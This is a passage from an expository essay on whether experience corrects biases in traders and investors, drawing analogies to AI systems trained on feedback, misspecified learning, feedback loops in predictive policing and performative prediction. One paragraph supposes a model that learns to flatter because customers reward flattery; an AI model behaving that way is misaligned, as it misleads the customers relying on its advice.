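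Random gains can strengthen the bias. In *The Effects of Experience on Investor Behavior*, Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2015) used the Indian lotteries to compare investors who had made a lucky gain with similar investors who had not. The lucky ones later showed a stronger disposition effect. In *Learning from Noise*, the same researchers (2020) found that winners whose shares rose also traded more in their other shares, as if the lottery had revealed some skill. Investors with many earlier allotments reacted less, because of either learning or selection. In *Transferring cognitive talent across domains to reduce the disposition effect in investment*, a laboratory study, participants with trading experience showed more of the bias in three sessions. This evidence is weaker because the researchers looked for the pattern only afterwards and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

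Experience of selling therefore probably reduces the reluctance to accept a loss, though by less than the 72% suggests. The eagerness to take gains remains, and feedback may be partly responsible. Selling at a gain brings in a profit whatever the share does next, so the seller has little reason to regret it.

### People who write trading algorithms

Guecioueur (2023), in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, studied a case closer to AI. Quantiacs, an online platform, runs contests in which people write algorithms that trade futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now). It ranks the algorithms by Sharpe ratio, which is an algorithm's return divided by how much that return fluctuates. The best entrants get a share of the profits on up to $1 million of investment. All entrants in a contest have the same data, and they can't change their algorithms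 once it has begun.

Guecioueur could not see the code but could see how much each algorithm traded when the platform updated a piece of economic data. If an algorithm trades heavily whenever the unemployment rate changes, its designer must have given unemployment a lot of weight. Guecioueur measured how familiar each variable was by how often it appeared in news articles and books, and used a machine-learning model to measure how well it predicted returns. The standard for designers was to weight each variable by its predictive power.

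Beginners' algorithms reacted strongly to familiar variables and only weakly to those that predicted returns. Experienced designers' algorithms reacted clearly to both. Guecioueur estimates that the experience of one contest led designers to use about 25 to 50 more variables. This is evidence that experience reduced the bias itself, though familiar variables still had some influence and even experienced designers ignored some of the useful data.

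Guecioueur also compared the same designers over time, which removes fixed differences in talent, and found that their performance improved too. When the platform added economic data between contests, beginners with access to it did no better than beginners without it, but experienced designers gained more than 2 points of Sharpe ratio, a very large difference. The study is observational because designers chose whether to enter another contest, though Guecioueur reports that self-selection does not explain this gain.

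The algorithms did not learn from these results. Each kept its designer's bias for a whole contest, much as a released model with frozen weights would. A person corrected the bias by looking at the results and writing a better algorithm.

### Conditions that the successes share

In the two experiments with the clearest results, the experimenters got people to make trades that the bias had kept them from making. Engelmann and Hollard required people to trade, and List paid them to. Dealers are under similar pressure because they earn their living by selling their stock. For an AI shopping assistant, the equivalent might be a rule that it recommend an unknown brand in a certain share of cases.

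The people who improved could also see fairly soon how a different choice had turned out. A collector who swaps an item gets the new one immediately. Quantiacs lets designers test an algorithm on past data before entering it, so they can compare a version that uses an unfamiliar variable with one that doesn't. Investors who sell a rising share get no such comparison unless they keep following its price.

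The feedback also worked against the bias. List's lottery tickets rewarded trading directly, and an algorithm that ignored useful data tended to earn a lower Sharpe ratio. If the lottery had rewarded people for filling in surveys instead, it would have given them no reason to trade. Scores for AI systems often neither reward nor penalize a bias, as with the ten equally good face creams.

Practice also helped most with decisions close to those that people had practised. List trained and tested his collectors on sports memorabilia at the same show. The Indian investors had plenty of practice at trading, yet they held on to shares that they had won in a lottery. In an experiment by Haigh and List, professional futures traders showed more of a related bias than students did.

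## Traders whom experience did not correct

### Professionals who see every loss

These futures traders showed a bias called myopic loss aversion. Loss-averse people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and myopic people judge a long-term investment by its latest movements. To someone who does both, a good investment looks worse the more often they check it, because a price that rises over the years still falls on many days. Investors who keep noticing these small losses will hold shares only if the reward is high. In 1995, the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler suggested that this helps to explain why American shares returned about 8% a year after inflation over a century, while safer assets returned about 1%.

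Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, tested 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units of money and chose how many to bet. A bet had one chance in three of winning two and a half times the stake and two chances in three of losing the stake. Half bet one round at a time and saw each result. The others chose one bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

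Suppose a loss counts δ times as much as an equal gain. A single bet of one unit is then worth (2.5 − 2δ)/3, which is positive only if δ is below 1.25. Three bets together lose money only if all three fail, which happens 8 times in 27. Their combined value is (37.5 − 24δ)/27, which is positive if δ is below about 1.56. Someone with a δ of 1.4 would therefore refuse one bet but accept three together. The odds are the same either way, so the size of the bet should not depend on whether results arrive one at a time or in threes.

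The traders bet 74 units on average when they saw results in threes and 46 when they saw every result, while the students bet 63 and 51. Haigh and List had expected professionals to show little of the bias, but the traders showed more of it than the students. In three further rounds, in which participants bet their own winnings, the traders again bet a much larger share when they saw only the combined result (60% against 39%), but the difference between traders and students was less certain.

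The experiment doesn't show that working on a trading floor makes the bias worse, since the job may attract people who already have it. It also varied two things at once, because participants who saw results three rounds at a time also had to commit for three rounds, so they could not react to a loss in between.

Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, avoided the second problem and tested professionals in conditions close to their ordinary work. A technology firm invited currency traders to try a new trading platform, without telling them it was part of an experiment. Each trader started with £1 million of virtual cash and could invest it in a fund that followed the US dollar. For every £500 of profit, the trader earned £1 of credit on a related platform. The fund slightly exaggerated upward movements in the dollar. Based on the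 previous year's prices, it would have risen in 96% of two-week periods, although from one second to the next it fell about as often as it rose.

Larson and colleagues randomly assigned traders to see the price either every second or every four hours. Both groups could trade whenever they liked. In the last fifth of the two-week trial, the four-hour group held 36.4% of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 27.4% for the every-second group. The four-hour group therefore took about a third more risk, and their final profits were 53% higher.

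The difference in risk is better evidence of bias than the difference in profit. The fund rose by 236% on average because of one exceptional week, so anyone who held more of it would have earned more. The groups began to differ clearly only in the last three days, which Larson and colleagues attribute to the time traders needed to discover that the fund tended to rise. The main comparison includes only 151 of the 342 people who registered, partly because many never logged in, so the two groups may have been less alike than they were at the start.

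Traders with more years in the market reacted to frequent prices about as strongly as the others. There were too few traders to rule out a moderate benefit from experience, but there was no sign of one. Showing traders prices less often did reduce the bias. Larson and colleagues mention that Bank Hapoalim, then Israel's largest manager of mutual funds, similarly switched from monthly to quarterly performance reports so that occasional falls would not frighten investors. Reporting less often changes what investors see without changing their loss aversion.

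Hueber and Schwaiger (2021), in *Debiasing Through Experience Sampling*, tried to correct the bias with simulated experience. They randomly assigned 894 students either to play Minesweeper or to watch simulations of the lottery that Haigh and List had used. The simulations compared keeping a bet constant with reducing it after each loss. In a test afterwards, the Minesweeper players showed significant myopic loss aversion, while the students who had watched the simulations did not.

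The difference between the two groups was not itself statistically significant, so it does not establish that the training worked. A reduction of about 10 percentage points became significant only after the researchers excluded the fastest and slowest tenth of participants and adjusted for characteristics such as age and investment experience. That makes the training worth testing again, but it is weak evidence that the training removes the bias. Readers could likewise conclude too soon that an update removed an AI system's bias if a study reports that the bias was detectable before the update but not after it, without testing whether the change was significant.

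### Investors who trust chart patterns

Technical analysis means forecasting prices from past prices and chart patterns. For example, its users take a high peak between two lower ones, a pattern called head and shoulders, as a sign that a rise is ending. Their trust in such signals is biased if they systematically overestimate how well the signals predict prices.

Zielonka, Białaszek and colleagues (2020), in *Don't fight the tape!*, asked 214 Polish investors who used technical analysis to rate 18 signals by how far they expected the Warsaw share index to rise or fall afterwards. Some signals came from technical analysis, and the researchers made up others. In one invented signal, the index fails for the second time in a row to reach four fifths of its latest maximum.

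The investors' average ratings of real and invented signals did not differ significantly for signals that a trend would continue. For signals of a reversal, the difference was significant but small. The investors gave the lowest ratings to patterns that suggested no direction, such as a price moving up and down in regular waves. They seem to have responded to anything that looked like a trend, whether or not it was an established signal.

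It is less clear whether they were wrong to do so, because Zielonka and colleagues did not measure how well any of the signals predicted the index. Some of the invented signals also contain real economic information, such as good news about industrial output after a series of falls, and an investor could reasonably expect prices to rise on that news. The survey is better evidence that these investors didn't distinguish established signals from new ones than that they trusted worthless ones.

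Hoffmann and Shefrin (2014), in *Technical analysis and individual investors*, matched the survey answers of clients of a Dutch discount broker with the clients' trades from 2000 to 2006. Clients who said they used technical analysis spread their money over fewer investments, traded more often and earned lower returns. LeCompte, in *Technical Analysis a Drag?*, a summary of the study, gives the shortfall as 0.7% a month (about 8% a year), of which 0.5% came from worse choices of investment and 0.2% from trading costs.

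The clients chose whether to use charts, so the charts may not have caused the shortfall. People who enjoy speculation may both study charts and trade too much. The survey took place in 2006, at the end of the period, so some clients may have turned to charts after losing money with other methods.

Neither study followed investors as they gained experience, and there seems to be no field experiment on whether experience weakens trust in charts. The available surveys and trading records show that many active investors use technical analysis and that its users tend to earn less, but they don't show how many others tried it and gave it up.

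Zielonka and colleagues compare chart patterns with the folk methods people have used for centuries to predict the sex of an unborn child. Even a useless method of this kind is right about half the time, and believers can count each success in its favour, which helps explain why their trust lasts. Chart patterns are vaguer, because one complicated chart can support opposite forecasts. An investor whose forecast fails can decide afterwards that the chart pointed the other way.

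### Currency traders who learned mainly to stop

Private currency traders find out within hours or days whether they have made money, so they have quick feedback to learn from. *What do retail FX traders learn?* (Hayley and Marsh, 2016) examined the daily records of 95,617 customers of an online trading platform between January 2010 and June 2012. The median customer traded or held a position on 20 days and lost an average of $5.56 on each of those days.

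Hayley and Marsh distinguish two ways traders might learn from experience. Traders may get better at trading, which economists call learning by doing, or they may discover that they are bad at it and quit. Many of these traders quit. Traders were more likely to quit after a losing day than after a profitable one, especially early on, and those who quit within ten active days had been losing about $30 a day.

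Such departures can look like learning, so Hayley and Marsh estimated the effect of experience in three ways. Their estimates imply these differences between a trader with 100 active days and a beginner:

| What the estimate compares | Difference in the chance of a profitable month |
|---|---|
| Experienced traders with beginners | +5.5 percentage points |
| Each trader with their own earlier results | −13.9 percentage points |
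| The same, adjusted for who stops trading | −6.4 percentage points |

The first estimate suggests that experience helps, but it doesn't separate learning from the effect of bad traders quitting. The second controls for fixed differences in talent and makes experience look harmful. It probably exaggerates the harm, because people who start with a lucky streak are more likely to continue, and their later results then fall back to normal. The third is meant to correct for this by using the share of traders in the same city who were active that month. It relies on the assumption that neighbours' activity affects whether a person trades but not how well.

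That assumption may not hold exactly, and when Hayley and Marsh measured experience by the number of trades, the fall in the chance of a profitable month was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that traders failed to improve is therefore stronger than the evidence that they got worse. But a lack of improvement in performance is, by itself, only weak evidence about whether any particular bias changed.

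Ben-David, Birru and Prokopenya (2018), in *Uninformative Feedback and Risk Taking*, studied a bias more directly, among private currency traders. Past success did not predict future success for these traders, so a good week gave them no reason to bet more. Yet they made larger and more frequent trades after gains, and their trade size jumped when the previous week's result went from a small loss to a small profit. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the traders were mistaking luck for skill. Novices reacted more strongly than experienced traders, which could mean that the bias fades with experience or that the most biased traders leave.

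Hayley and Marsh found the same habit, and it hardly faded in their data. Traders traded about 20% more after a profitable day than after a losing one during their first ten active days, and still 19% more beyond the 50th. Part of this reaction may have been sensible, because traders with good records on this platform went on to win somewhat more often, perhaps because exchange rates followed trends in those years. But traders were also about 4 percentage points more likely to increase their trading after gaining a cent than after losing one, and a two-cent difference is not evidence of skill.

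Larger bets may also explain how people can lose more after months of trading. Customers with more than 50 active days made money about as often after their 50th day (51% of days) as in their first ten (52%), but their average loss rose from about $5 a day to about $24.

### A first year that lasts for decades

Private currency traders are mostly amateurs who trade for a short time. *Experience Effects on Wall Street vs. Main Street* (Christoffersen, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 330 finance professionals who had worked in finance for a median of 21 years. It used forecasts they made between 2003 and 2017 for a monthly German survey, which asks where the DAX, the country's main share index, will stand in six months.

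Traders who had experienced higher returns during their careers predicted higher returns, and the earliest returns affected their forecasts most. The years in which they had worked should not have mattered, because they could all look up the full history of the index. The table shows the first year's estimated share of the weight on all returns since the start of a career, and the share it would have if every year counted equally.

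| Time in the industry | Estimated weight of first year | Weight if all years counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 67% | 50% |
| 4 years | 50% | 25% |
| 21 years | 28% | 5% |

Christoffersen and colleagues estimate that someone who started in a year like 2008, when the DAX fell by about 40%, might need more than 45 years to lose the resulting pessimism entirely. The exact figure depends on the type of curve they fitted to the weights, but new experience clearly corrected the first impression very slowly, even in people whose job was to forecast the index.

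An experiment with 741 private investors suggests why. All watched a random series of returns and then invested. Some forecast each value before seeing it, while others only recalled the latest one. Only the forecasters relied too heavily on early returns. Because the researchers assigned the tasks at random, this is good evidence that forecasting with immediate feedback can itself produce the bias. The forecasters gave too much weight to returns that matched their expectations and too little to those that surprised them.

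Christoffersen and colleagues compare this to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a learner records how well its past actions turned out but doesn't model its environment. Such a learner may find a satisfactory action early and then rarely try anything else. Many AI systems learn this way. Early training can also have lasting effects on neural networks, though it is only loosely comparable to a person's first year at work.

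### Two conditions for learned skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop reliable intuitions when the environment is regular enough to offer cues that predict what will happen, and when people have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

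An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable, so practice improves play. Experienced nurses in intensive care for newborns can sometimes recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test confirms it, because the illness produces early signs that they have seen in many cases. Kahneman and Klein think useful public cues are unlikely to exist for shares, since prices would already reflect them. CFA Institute's *Daniel Kahneman Financial Advisers Aren't Immune from the Illusion of Skill* (2012) quotes Kahneman on whether the first condition holds: "yes for diagnosticians, no for stock pickers."

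The private currency traders got plenty of feedback, but their environment was very irregular. A standard statistical test needs about 4,900 days of results to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that wins on 52% of days from one that wins on 50%. That is nearly 20 years of full-time trading. The median customer in Hayley and Marsh's data was active for 20 days. Such a person can mistake a lucky week for evidence that a method works, though it is almost no evidence at all.

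Users of technical analysis face much the same difficulty, made worse by signals vague enough to fit any outcome. The German professionals also forecast something very hard to predict. They got regular feedback, but one forecast a month gives only 252 results in 21 years.

The designers of trading algorithms in Guecioueur's study still learned to use data that predicted returns. They could test a method on years of past prices in an afternoon, which gave them a much better chance of finding weak regularities than living through those years would have. This suggests that the two conditions partly make up for each other. The weaker the cues, the more results a person needs to learn them.

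Kahneman and Klein's two conditions explain myopic loss aversion less well. In Haigh and List's lottery, everyone knew the exact odds, so there were no hidden cues to learn. The traders' mistake was in how they weighed losses, and knowing the odds did not prevent it. To notice the mistake, a trader would have to compare their own choices under frequent and infrequent reports, which ordinary work does not allow. The conditions explain when people can learn to predict well, but someone can meet both and still keep a bias that has little to do with prediction.

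List's card traders, by contrast, did not have to forecast a market, only to find out that parting with an item was bearable.

### What carries over to AI systems

None of these studies tested an AI system, so any lesson for AI is an argument by analogy. Kahneman and Klein's conditions carry over fairly well because they mostly concern the environment. Whether a program passes a fixed set of tests is predictable, and a coding assistant can get the result within seconds. A model that picks shares faces the same unpredictable prices as a human trader. The conditions also apply to each task separately. Kahneman and Klein observe that auditors may judge unpaid bills well but signs of fraud badly. Likewise, a model that has learned a lot from feedback on one task may have learned nothing about another.

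Reinforcement learning closely parallels the traders' reaction to lucky weeks. The algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely, even when the reward was due to chance. If a trading model buys at random and the market happens to rise, a reward based on profit will make it more likely to buy again.

However, an AI developer can combine the experience of many copies of a model. The 4,900 results that would take one trader nearly 20 years to accumulate could come from 4,900 customers in a day. Chance successes and failures would then largely cancel out if the results were independent. If all the copies bought the same share on the same morning, the developer would have something closer to one result than to thousands. Pooling also does not remove an error that affects every result in the same direction, such as the bias introduced when customers consistently reward flattery.

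A mistaken lesson does more harm when copies of a model share it. The German forecasters started work in different years, so some were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and averaging their forecasts would cancel part of the error. Copies of a model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistake. If a developer retrains the model on an unusually good year for shares, every customer may get advice that is too optimistic.

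Private traders usually bear the losses from their own bad trades. In Hayley and Marsh's data, losses did not make people better at trading, but they led many to stop. When professionals are wrong, some of the losses can fall on others. Of the German forecasters who answered a follow-up question, 55% had outside clients who used their forecasts. When an AI system makes a bad recommendation, all of the losses fall on others. A customer loses money or a seller loses a sale, and the model does not change.

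A model also stays in the market after a run of failures, when a losing trader might leave. Its dissatisfied customers leave instead and stop giving feedback. The developer of a share-picking assistant may then get most of its ratings from people whose shares happened to rise, and a new version trained on those ratings would learn from their luck. To avoid this, the developer would have to track how the recommendations turned out for the customers who left.

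## Why plentiful feedback can leave a wrong belief in place

Keeping track of the customers who left would give that developer a fairer record to learn from. But a learner can keep a mistaken belief even when its record is long and accurate. Its assumptions may rule out the truth, so that it finds another explanation for every result. Or its decisions may determine which results it sees, and leave out the ones that would correct it. Both problems occur in people and machines, and more feedback of the same kind doesn't fix either one.

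### Assumptions that leave out the truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one a probability, called its prior. After every result, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that result if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A true hypothesis with a small prior can become more probable, but a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

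Suppose a trader follows a worthless chart signal, so half of the trades win. The trader is certain that the signal works and considers only two possibilities: good execution, with which 70% of trades should win, and bad execution, such as buying too late, with which 60% should win. If 50 of the first 100 trades win, that record is about 800 times more likely under bad execution than under good execution. A trader who began undecided between the two is now 99.9% sure that the execution was poor, and still certain that the signal works. The record is nearly eight times more likely still if the signal is worthless, but the trader ruled that out at the start. The trader therefore practises placing orders faster and keeps using the signal.

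The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. If p(y) is the true probability of an outcome y and q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)) over all outcomes. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. For the trader, it is 0.020 for bad execution and 0.087 for good execution. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) shows why this measure determines which hypothesis the evidence comes to favour. With each result, the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses moves, on average, by the difference between their divergences. Here the difference is 0.067 per trade in favour of bad execution, which over 100 trades produces the factor of about 800.

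The learner's beliefs therefore concentrate near whichever of its wrong hypotheses diverges least from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove this for a broad class of models in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. If several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, beliefs need not settle, as Berk (1966) had already shown in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. For example, if a coin is fair and the learner allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, its opinion will keep swinging between the two.

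If the trader had given the worthless-signal hypothesis a prior probability of one in a million instead of zero, it would have become as probable as bad execution after about 680 trades on average. But a more flexible excuse would make the error impossible to detect from the trading record. If the trader believed that the signal was right 70% of the time and that clumsiness spoiled two of every seven winning trades, they would expect half of all trades to win, which is what happens. To tell the explanations apart, the trader would have to change something, for example by letting a computer place the orders.

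Much of machine learning uses the same measure. Pretraining lowers the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. This average equals the divergence from the true probabilities plus a constant, so training pushes the model towards the closest match that its design allows. A large language model can represent so many patterns that its design rarely rules out the truth altogether, but a simpler program's design is more likely to. Suppose a shop's program predicts returns from a product's brand but has no information about packaging. If small brands use jars that leak, the program will wrongly attribute the returns to customers disliking the creams themselves, and a million more returns will only make its estimate more precise.

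Esponda and Pouzo extend the theory to learners whose actions affect what they observe. In what they call a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner's actions are best given its belief, and its belief is the closest available fit to the results of those actions. They prove that behaviour can settle only at such an equilibrium.

One of their examples, taken from Tversky and Kahneman, is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Suppose each student's successive performances are independent, so nothing the instructor says has any effect. A bad performance will still usually be followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one. The instructor does not know this and attributes any change to the praise or criticism. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism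 and get worse by the same amount after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise some above-average performances too. In the model, only the penalty for being unfair limits this. As that penalty approaches zero, the instructor stops praising anyone.

A wrong belief doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a taxpayer who wrongly thinks that the tax on each extra pound is the same at every income. This person learns the correct rate for their own income, and so works the right amount. Someone who mistakes their average tax rate for the rate on the next pound will work too much if higher incomes face higher rates. A test of decisions alone would miss the first taxpayer's error, which could still do harm if the tax system changed.

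### Two hundred rounds of the same problem

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested whether people give up a wrong way of reasoning when the feedback is accurate, plentiful and independent of their choices. Students heard about 100 projects, 15 successes and 85 failures. A computer picked one at random and ran a test on it that was right 80% of the time. The students had to state how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive. The test would be positive for 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures, so the correct answer is 12/29, or 41%.

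More than half of the students answered 80%. They used the accuracy of the test and ignored how rare successes are, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Fewer than 5% gave the correct answer. The students then faced the same problem for 200 rounds, with a new project each time. After each round they saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded, and a list of all past results stayed on the screen. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $25.

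A second group faced the same problem without learning how many projects were successes or how accurate the test was. These students could only guess at first and had to rely on the results. There were 64 students in each of these two groups, and further groups received extra help:

| What the students received | Average answer after 200 rounds (correct: 41%) |
|---|---|
| Both figures | 54% |
| No figures | 46% |
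| Both figures, then a message if their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| Both figures and a running summary of the results | 44% |
| No figures and a running summary of the results | 41% |

Students who knew the figures had enough information to solve the problem before the first round, yet they finished further from the correct answer than students without them. The difference came from those who began with base-rate neglect, whose final answers were 15 percentage points higher than those of the students without the figures. The other students who knew the figures did about as well as the students without them.

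Confidence seems to have been a large part of the problem. A single message telling students that their first answer was wrong brought the average down to 43%, and those who had begun with base-rate neglect then learned almost as well as the others. In another version, students could lock in an answer for all remaining rounds, although this did not let them leave early. Only half of the students who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds of results, compared with 94% of those who did not know them.

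Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to separate students' confidence in their first answer from their inattention to results. A student's new estimate is (ηp<sub>0</sub> + σnf)/(η + σn), where p<sub>0</sub> is the first answer, η is the number of observations that answer counts for, n is the number of results seen, f is the share of those results that were successes, and σ is the share of results that the student effectively uses. For positive tests, η was 4.2 for students with the figures and 2.2 for those without, and σ was 0.10 with the figures and 0.18 without. Students with the figures gave more weight to their first answer, and they learned only about as much from ten results as a fully attentive person would from one. By this estimate, confidence and inattention mattered about equally.

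Knowing the figures from the start helped some students when the problem changed. By the end, summaries of past results had brought almost everyone close to the right answer on the original problem. Both groups then received the figures for a new problem, in which 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% accurate. This time, 25% of the students who had known the original figures from the start neglected the base rate, compared with 47% of those who had not. Seeing their reasoning fail had taught some of the first group what was wrong with it, although the group's average answers were still far from correct. These results therefore don't show that people learn better without explanations. The figures hindered learning because most people misused them with confidence, so an instructor who gives people such information should probably also warn them about the usual mistake.

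The researchers found a similar pattern in a voting game. Players voted for either a safe $6 or a risky option that paid $10 or nothing. The risky option took effect only if a computer also voted for it, and the computer did so only when the option would pay $10, so voting for it could never pay less than $6. After 99 rounds, 57% of players who knew the full rules voted for the risky option, compared with 75% of players who did not know the amounts or how the computer voted. When the researchers made the description of the same game deliberately complicated, players who knew the rules were less sure of themselves and the gap almost disappeared (70% against 73%).

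Only part of this applies to AI. A model in training can't lose interest in the data, because the developer decides what it processes. But a strong starting belief takes more evidence to change, whether in a student or a program.

### Bad luck that nobody checks

Esponda and colleagues kept the students' answers from affecting the feedback. Outside the laboratory, people's decisions often determine what they find out. Someone who has one bad meal at a restaurant may never return, and so never discover that the cook was ill that night. If the cook had an unusually good night, the customer will come back and find that the food is ordinary.

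Learners correct their overestimates because they return to options they like, but their underestimates tend to last because they avoid options they dislike. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after a cat that has jumped on a hot stove and will never again jump on any stove, even a cold one. They show that it produces a bias against risky and unfamiliar options, even in a learner with no dislike of risk. Learners come to avoid risky options because these more often start with a bad result.

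The learner doesn't have to avoid an option completely for this to happen. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers someone who tries an option twice and then ten more times if the average result was positive, but only once more if it was negative. The true average is zero. If the first two results average +1, the ten new ones dilute them, and the expected final average is 1/6. If the first two average −1, the single new result hardly changes the picture, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the final estimate is too low on average. In general the expected error is

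−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)),

where k is the number of first tries, h and l are the numbers of further tries after a good and a bad start, and σ is here the standard deviation of the results. With σ = 1, the learner underestimates the option by 0.14 on average, and about 59% of such learners end up with a negative estimate.

Bayesian learners who allow for sample size avoid the error on average, but most of them still end up too pessimistic, and a minority's high estimates balance theirs. Denrell notes that the bias disappears as results accumulate, which happens only if the learner keeps trying the option.

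Errors can also last when a learner's assumptions are correct and it never rules out the truth. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a Bayesian learner of this kind. It repeatedly chooses an amount x and observes an outcome α + βx plus random noise, without knowing α or β. If its choices respond smoothly to its beliefs, then under fairly mild conditions the probability that it ever learns the true values is zero.

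In an invented example, a firm's sales average 10 + 4x, where x is its level of advertising, and advertising costs x²/2. The most profitable level is 4, but the firm believes that sales average 14 + 2x, so it chooses 2. At that level both formulas give 18, so average sales match what the firm expects. The results give the firm no reason to revise its belief, even though it underestimates the effect of advertising and earns an average profit of 16 when it could earn 18.

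Random ups and downs in sales change the firm's beliefs a little, and with them its spending. The firm can learn something about what advertising does from these changes in spending, but as it becomes more certain, it changes its spending less and so learns less. Kaji and colleagues prove that the total information can stay too small to correct the error. Two firms with the same starting beliefs may end up with opposite errors through luck alone.

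The result covers automated systems that choose whatever looks best right now, a rule that Kaji and colleagues consider natural for AI agents handling a repeated decision. It does not cover a firm that adjusts its budget to hit a fixed sales target, which may well learn the truth, or a planner who values information for its own sake.

### Records that follow the decisions

A learner sometimes sees no outcome for the options it rejects. An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. A court finds out whether a prisoner commits another crime only if it releases the prisoner. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

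Records that show outcomes only for the people a system selected can make a biased system look excellent. If a hiring program selects 40 of 100 applicants and 36 of them do well, it seems to be right 90% of the time. That figure would be the same whether all 60 rejected applicants would have done badly or 54 of them would have done well. The program can learn from its four bad hires but not from its wrongful rejections, because the data don't show how rejected applicants would have done.

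*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how such records can turn a small difference into a huge one. Its model has a city with two neighbourhoods, one police officer, and an urn containing red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. Each day, the model draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the model adds another ball of the same colour. The mix of balls represents the system's current belief about where crime happens.

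If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, a fair system would send about 52% of patrols to the second. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn system eventually sends every patrol there, because more patrols find more crime, which leads to more patrols. Even if the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the system does not reliably settle on an equal split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, it is equally likely to settle on any division of patrols.

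Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from Oakland, California, using past police records as the starting point and estimates of drug use from health surveys as the true crime rates. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the urn system sent it all of them. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not remove it. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police forces used. Its division of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right one.

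Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the system drops 90% of the crimes officers discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, this brought the urn system to roughly the correct division. The method relies on officers and residents recording crime at its true rate, which the researchers doubt. If officers search people more readily in one neighbourhood, the corrected records will still exaggerate its crime rate. The method also needs some visits to both neighbourhoods, because if officers never visit one, there are no records of discovered crime there to correct.

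### Predictions that change what they predict

In the policing example, the crime rates stay fixed and only the records are misleading. Sometimes a prediction changes the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative.

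Suppose that, on equal terms, 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another would repay. The bank offers better terms to groups it expects to repay more often. As a result, a group's repayment rate rises above its equal-terms rate by 0.3 points for every point the bank's prediction is above 50%, and falls below it by the same amount for every point the prediction is below 50%. These figures are invented, but the rule comes from an example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper. A model trained on the original data predicts 60% and 40%. Once the bank uses it, 63% and 37% repay. A retrained model predicts those rates, which then become 63.9% and 36.1%. With further retraining, the rates settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%.

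Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, because retraining on the new data gives back the same model. Its predictions are right on average, so comparing them with outcomes would reveal nothing wrong. Yet the model has widened the gap between the groups from 20 points to almost 29. If the bank chose the model with the smallest squared error, allowing for the model's effect on borrowers, the gap would be even wider, at 35 points, because outcomes are easier to predict when their probabilities are further from 50%.

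Their main result is that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model and the measure of error is shaped roughly like a smooth bowl with one lowest point. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. For a large neural network, the error as a function of the weights doesn't have this shape, so the result gives no guarantee for chatbots.

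*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers a more hopeful result. A video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. But watching time also depends on the video's quality, which the predictions don't change. Let s be the part of watching time that comes from quality, f the current prediction, β the strength of the platform's influence, and δ the developer's penalty on large predictions. The next prediction is then (s + βf)/(1 + δ). If β is 3 and there is no penalty, predictions roughly triple every round. With a penalty of 6, they settle at s/(1 + δ − β), which is a quarter of s. These predictions are too low, but they rank the videos correctly by quality.

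The ranking is correct only if the platform influences every video equally. Suppose a shop works the same way but promotes famous brands more strongly, with β = 3 for a famous cream and β = 1 for an unknown one. If both creams are equally good, the predictions settle at s/4 for the famous cream and s/6 for the unknown one, so the famous cream scores 50% higher. Hardt's analysis allows for such differences, but it requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data.

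### The lender that never lends

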